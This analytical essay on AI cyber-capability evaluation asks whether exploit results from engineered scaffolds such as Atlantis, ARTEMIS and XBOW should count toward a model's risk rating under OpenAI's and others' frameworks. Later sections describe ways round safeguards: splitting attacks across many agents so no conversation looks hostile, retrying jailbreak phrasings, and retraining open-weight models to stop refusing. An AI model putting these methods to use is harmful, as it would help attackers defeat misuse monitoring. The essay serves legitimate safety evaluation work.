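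Contamination is harder to rule out, because the competition's organisers have been publishing the challenges since the final. Claude Opus 4.6 found 92% of the flaws OpenSSF tried from the final and 80% of the flaws in the wider CRSBench set. The model may have scored higher on the final's flaws because it had seen them in training, or because they were easier to find. Prior exposure would raise the newer model's score in the plain agent and leave the engineered system less to add, so testers might wrongly conclude that engineering no longer matters.

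Fresh planted flaws would solve this problem, but making them takes time. Five researchers spent 15 person-weeks on Gondar's benchmark, which has 34 flaws that didn't come from the competition. That is a little over two working days per flaw, so 50 fresh flaws would take about 22 person-weeks. Testers could run the newer model on both the fresh and old flaws and check whether it does unexpectedly well on the old ones.

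The cost depends mostly on the spending limit for model calls. With 300 tasks, three attempts each and CRSBench's $30 limit, the four set-ups that use a model would cost at most $108,000 in model calls. Computing for all five set-ups would add about $23,000 at CRSBench's average rate, bringing the total to well under half of what the finalists spent in the scored round. But $30 may be too little for Atlantis, which averaged $555 in model calls per challenge. At that average, model calls alone would cost about $2 million for the same experiment. Testers could use the $30 limit for all the tasks and a $555 limit for about 50 of the hardest, which would add up to $333,000.

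An engineered system may also limit a strong model. OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026) for 13 July include a comparison by someone who had searched for bugs both inside and outside OSS-CRS. An agent outside it could look for one kind of mistake in many projects, as human researchers often do. OSS-CRS could not carry knowledge from one project to another, resume an earlier search or choose its own targets. A new model might therefore score lower in Atlantis than in Claude Code, and the low score would be weak evidence of what the model could do in a better system.

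Testers could deal with this by running several scaffolds, including a plain agent, and using the best result. They should choose the best scaffold on practice tasks and then report its score on new ones, because the highest of several scores tends to overstate how good that scaffold is. If three scaffolds would each solve 60% of tasks in the long run, and their chance errors on a 100-task test are independent, the highest of the three scores will average about 64%. That four-point error is almost as large as the headroom in the invented example.

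## Should an engineered system's results count toward a model's risk rating?

If GPT-5.6 Sol, running inside ARTEMIS, broke into AISI's "Zero Energy" range, OpenAI would have to decide whether to count the success toward the model's risk rating. A model's rating determines which safeguards it needs, and sometimes whether its developer may keep working on it.

### What the frameworks require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of cyber capability. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if, with tools, it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. A High model needs safeguards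 before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

OpenAI's testers are supposed to elicit as much capability from a model as the attacker in the company's threat model could. They must use the strongest settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the "best presently-available scaffolds". If OpenAI plans to release the model's weights, they should also consider what attackers could gain by training it further. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's capability and promises to reassess its results when scaffolds improve.

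Atlantis, RoboDuck and ARTEMIS are free to download, so they seem to qualify as available scaffolds. XBOW's system doesn't seem to, at least for a tester who wants to run it independently. But the framework doesn't define "available", and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a rating based on any of these systems.

In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. The new framework repeats the lower-bound rule and adds safety margins. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. The new framework is also slightly clearer about whose resources matter, since the middle of its three cyber tiers concerns substantial help to "small organizations". OpenAI still bases its own ratings on the older framework (OpenAI, 2026).

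The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required tests on models without safety training. Testers also had to consider the scaffolding, extra training and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. The policy set no formal threshold for cyber capabilities, although Anthropic promised to keep monitoring them. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, so the 2025 wording may no longer apply.

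The 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework called for "appropriate scaffolding" so that tests would cover the systems people were likely to build with the model. This suggests a standard based on future users' systems rather than any particular attacker's budget, but Google decides what is appropriate.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the most specific. Companies that sign it promise to elicit a model's capabilities with at least state-of-the-art methods, matched to what realistic misusers could achieve. They must also match the scaffolding and tools of systems that people already build around similar models, if they know of such systems and can't rule out a similar use of their own model. Atlantis and XBOW's product are fairly good examples of such systems. The Code provides the strongest written support for testing models inside engineered systems, though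 it doesn't specify how to divide credit for the results between the model and the system around it.

These texts leave companies a lot of freedom. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The scores cover only written promises, so a company's actual testing may be better or worse.

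### Why the full system might count

The people a threshold is meant to protect don't care which component of a system found the flaw. OpenAI defines Critical by what a model with tools can do, so a score from a model with tools seems to be the right kind of evidence.

The *Preparedness Framework* also covers agentic systems that greatly extend what AI can do, including those OpenAI uses only internally. If OpenAI had built ARTEMIS around a new model and the system had performed far better than anything before it, the company would have had to assess the whole system. It would be odd to ignore the same system because a university team built it.

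Engineered systems also keep improving after a model's release. With OSS-CRS, someone could run a new model inside Atlantis within days of its release. Stelling and colleagues point out that better scaffolding can require new safeguards even when the model hasn't changed.

A commercial system is less useful to an attacker than a published one they can copy, because a criminal can't simply order an XBOW test of someone else's website. The argument for counting a system's results toward a model's risk rating is therefore stronger for published systems.

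### Why it might not

If a developer withheld a model from the public, attackers would still have the kind of fuzzer that found more than half of the planted flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge. OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if the harm is "net new", meaning people couldn't cause it at the same scale or cost with tools from about 2021. A crash that an ordinary fuzzer finds in six hours doesn't meet that standard.

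However, OpenAI uses this test to choose which categories to track, not to score individual models. Its threshold for High biological capability explicitly compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, but its cyber thresholds don't. The framework therefore gives some support in principle for subtracting the fuzzer's contribution, but doesn't require it.

The available figures are also a problem because outsiders can check XBOW's claims only in part, and none included a comparison with a plain agent. If such figures counted towards a rating, a security company could influence how governments and customers treat a model by publishing an impressive benchmark result. The model's developer would also have an incentive to pick a weak system and report that the system made little difference.

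Skilled attackers may also gain the least from a capable model. A team that can build something like Atlantis already includes experts who know how to find flaws, so the model may mostly save them time. People who couldn't do that work themselves would gain the most, but they probably can't build the system either. A rating of how much a model helps small organisations might therefore overstate the danger if it were based on results that required two years of engineering by 46 people.

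Overrating a model has drawbacks too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that Astra's safety checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. If every model with a good fuzzer attached counted as High, the rating would also stop distinguishing dangerous models from ordinary ones.

### How the two sides answer each other

Supporters of counting an engineered system's results can accept the point about fuzzers and still defend most of their position. Some flaws, including seven of the Java flaws that Gondar found, take both a model and a fuzzer to find. Attackers would have missed these flaws without the model, so there is no reason to leave them out of its rating.

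They also have a good reply to the argument about skilled teams. Once one team has built the system, anyone can copy it. AI tools wrote most of FuzzingBrain, so even building a system may soon not need many experts. Saving experts time can also be dangerous in itself, because a group that attacks ten companies a month might be able to attack a thousand.

The opponents can answer that copying a system is harder than it seems. Even people who knew Atlantis well needed several days to move its main parts to OSS-CRS. A copied CRS also stops after making the target program crash, so a novice would still have to write the exploit and get into a network. This objection is strong for Atlantis but weaker for ARTEMIS, which already attacks networks and has public code.

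Reliance on company figures is an easier problem to solve. A developer can run the published systems itself, or have an institute such as AISI run them, instead of trusting the vendor's results. For private systems, an independent tester could inspect the logs and require that a plain agent be run on the same tasks.

A better objection from opponents is that there is no natural limit on which systems to count. If future systems count, a developer can never show that a model is below a threshold, because someone might always build a better system. Supporters therefore need a cut-off. They could count only systems that exist when the model is released and repeat the test every six months, which would fit OpenAI's promise to reassess its results.

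### Four rules applied to one model

Suppose a developer has a set of 100 tasks, each of which requires finding and exploiting a flaw in well-protected software. The developer treats a model as having reached High once it solves 60 of them, and its new model's results are close to that threshold. All the numbers are invented.

| Set-up | Tasks solved, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Plain agent | 52 |
| Engineered system with the model switched off | 30 |
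| Solved by at least one of these two | 62 |
| Engineered system with the model | 68 |

The developer also gives an outside security company two weeks with the model before release. The company's private system solves 64 tasks, but nobody runs it without the model.

| Rule | Score | High? |
|---|---|---|
| Count the full system score | 68 | Yes |
| Count only the gain over the system without the model | 38 | No |
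| Add a margin of 5 points to the plain agent's score | 57 | No |
| Add a margin of 10 points | 62 | Yes |
| Give an outside builder access and count its full score | 64 | Yes |

Counting the full score is simple and hard to evade, but it can give a model credit for work it didn't do. If another system's tools solved 58 tasks on their own, a poor model that added two more would be rated High. The developer would then restrict the model because of results from a fuzzer that anyone can download.

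Counting only the gain has the opposite fault of understating the model's ability. The rule gives the model 38 points, although it solved 52 tasks as a plain agent, without the system. The subtraction removes 20 tasks that the model can solve alone, because the fuzzer can solve them too.

A better version would leave out only the tasks that the tools can solve and the plain agent can't. There are ten of these, since the tools and the plain agent solve 62 tasks between them and the plain agent solves 52. If the full system's 68 solved tasks include all 62, leaving out the ten gives 58. The plain agent solves 52 of those, and the headroom is the other six, which need the model and the system together.

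A safety margin is the rule that takes the least work because it needs no engineered system. But the choice between 5 and 10 points decides the rating here, and the evidence doesn't support a single margin for every test. On XBOW's public web tasks, PentestGPT V2 beat Codex by 3 to 5 points and a bare shell by about 30. In the AI Cyber Challenge patching tests, some purpose-built designs did worse than Claude Code, which would suggest no margin. A developer could set a separate margin for each type of task, preferably before seeing the model's score.

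Outside access produces better measurements, but someone still needs a rule for counting them. In this example, the company's score of 64 is enough for a High rating if the full score counts, but the better version of the gain rule also requires a run with the model switched off.

Something like this already happens. XBOW was in a small group that tested GPT-5.5 for about two weeks before its release, and Ziegler reported that the model did so well when given source code that XBOW's benchmark was no longer useful. But XBOW's account doesn't suggest that the results affected OpenAI's rating. Two weeks may also be too short for a company to adapt its system to a new model. And letting more companies test a model with its safeguards off gives attackers more places to steal access to it.

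The better version of the gain rule seems the fairest of these, because it counts everything attackers can do with the model that they couldn't do without it. Outside access would help apply the rule to private systems if the builders agreed to a run with the model off. A small margin could then cover systems that nobody has built yet.

None of this would settle the invented case, though. With 100 tasks, a score of 58 has a standard error of about 5 points, which is too large to distinguish it from 60. Even the plain agent's 52 is only about 1.6 standard errors below 60, so it doesn't rule out a true score of 60. If the developer followed OpenAI's practice of treating a model as over the threshold unless it can rule that out, it would probably choose High under any of the sensible rules. Testing on more tasks would help more than a better argument about the fuzzer.

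### How OpenAI's ratings changed in 2026

OpenAI warned that its August 2025 results for GPT-5 were probably lower bounds but still rated the model below High. GPT-5 scored 27% on a CTF test in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. By December, OpenAI was planning as though every new model could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

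| Date in 2026 | Model | OpenAI's cyber rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Treated as High |
| 7 August | GPT-6 Astra, before release | Critical not ruled out |
| 1 September | GPT-6 Astra | Critical |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical |

As a precaution, OpenAI applied its High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex without definite proof that the model had reached the High threshold. It therefore didn't need to know how much better the model would perform in an engineered system. OpenAI took a similar approach to Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which it published the day after concluding that it couldn't rule out Critical capability.

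The final rating relied on more direct evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled from training. OpenAI therefore made a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8 that became public after the model's training data ended. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two zero-days during the test.

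OpenAI's experts also tested the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. For the browser, Astra built a complete attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI concluded that the model met the Critical threshold.

Irregular also tested Astra and saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra was barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection (52% against 51%). Irregular's results may differ from OpenAI's because Irregular used harder targets, or because OpenAI's experts gave the model more time or a better scaffold. Neither company has published enough about its set-up to tell. If the extra time or better scaffold explains the difference, a developer that relied only on Irregular's tests might have given Astra a lower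 risk rating.

OpenAI kept the research harness the same and changed the model when it compared GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained further for security work, with GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Cyber produced working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, against 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI figures relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Of the 948 flaws, 588 were previously unknown, The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports. Like XBOW's comparisons, this is good evidence that the newer model is better, but it doesn't measure headroom.

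The written rules have changed more slowly than the ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the *Preparedness Framework* before any model reached Critical, and it was supposed to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. It paused some of Astra's training, and it promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to extend the framework to cover safeguards during training as well as release. But the April 2025 version still appears to be the latest. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release but doesn't replace the framework.

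### What headroom affects after the top rating

OpenAI has no level above Critical, so a better scaffold can't raise Astra's rating any further. It can still affect whether the safeguards work. An engineered system may divide an attack into dozens of small jobs and give each to a new agent, so that no single conversation looks like an attack. OpenAI says it has improved its safeguards' ability to use context from several conversations, and that it monitors high-risk users over a longer history. Testing those defences properly requires a system that divides its work this way, rather than a plain agent running in one long conversation.

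A single-attempt refusal rate is also a poor guide to how often a program that keeps retrying will get through. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, a system that tried ten phrasings of a request would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses classifiers and account monitoring.

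The risk of a restricted version depends on what an engineered system can do with it while the safeguards are on. The exploit results in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* came from a version with special access for defenders, so they don't show what the ordinary public version could do inside ARTEMIS. To find out, testers would have to run both versions in a plain agent and in an engineered system. If the public version did much better in the engineered system than in the plain agent, the restriction would be weaker than its refusal rate suggests.

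The least restricted models probably go to the users with the best systems. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers because of concerns about misuse. Its access programme is for work such as penetration testing and writing exploits, so many customers probably have specialised tools already. A plain-agent test would be a particularly bad guide to what these customers, or someone who stole their login details, could do. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to vetted partners for similar reasons, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in the model's system card.

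Headroom can still change a weaker model's risk rating. This no longer applies to OpenAI's recent cheap models, because even Luna, the fastest and least expensive of the three models in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), has the High safeguards. It applies more to small models from other developers and to open-weight models, whose published scores may be just below a threshold.

A mistake in rating an open-weight model is also harder to correct. When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can tighten the safeguards or withdraw access if a better system appears after release. The developer can't do either for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Those people can also train the model to stop refusing and run it for as long as they can pay for the computing. Reflection reports that its open-weight model Beam needs three to four times less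 computing to run than many similar models, so an attacker can make several times as many attempts for the same money.

Reflection had Irregular test Beam's hacking ability before release, which is a good start. For a model like Beam, which can't be withdrawn after release, the developer should also test the model in at least one published engineered system and allow a larger safety margin than it would for one it could withdraw.

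However, rating open-weight models too high could give OpenAI a mistaken reason to relax its safeguards. OpenAI may relax them if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, under certain conditions, including that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Counting a fuzzer's work as an open-weight model's ability could make it seem that a company had released such a model when none had.
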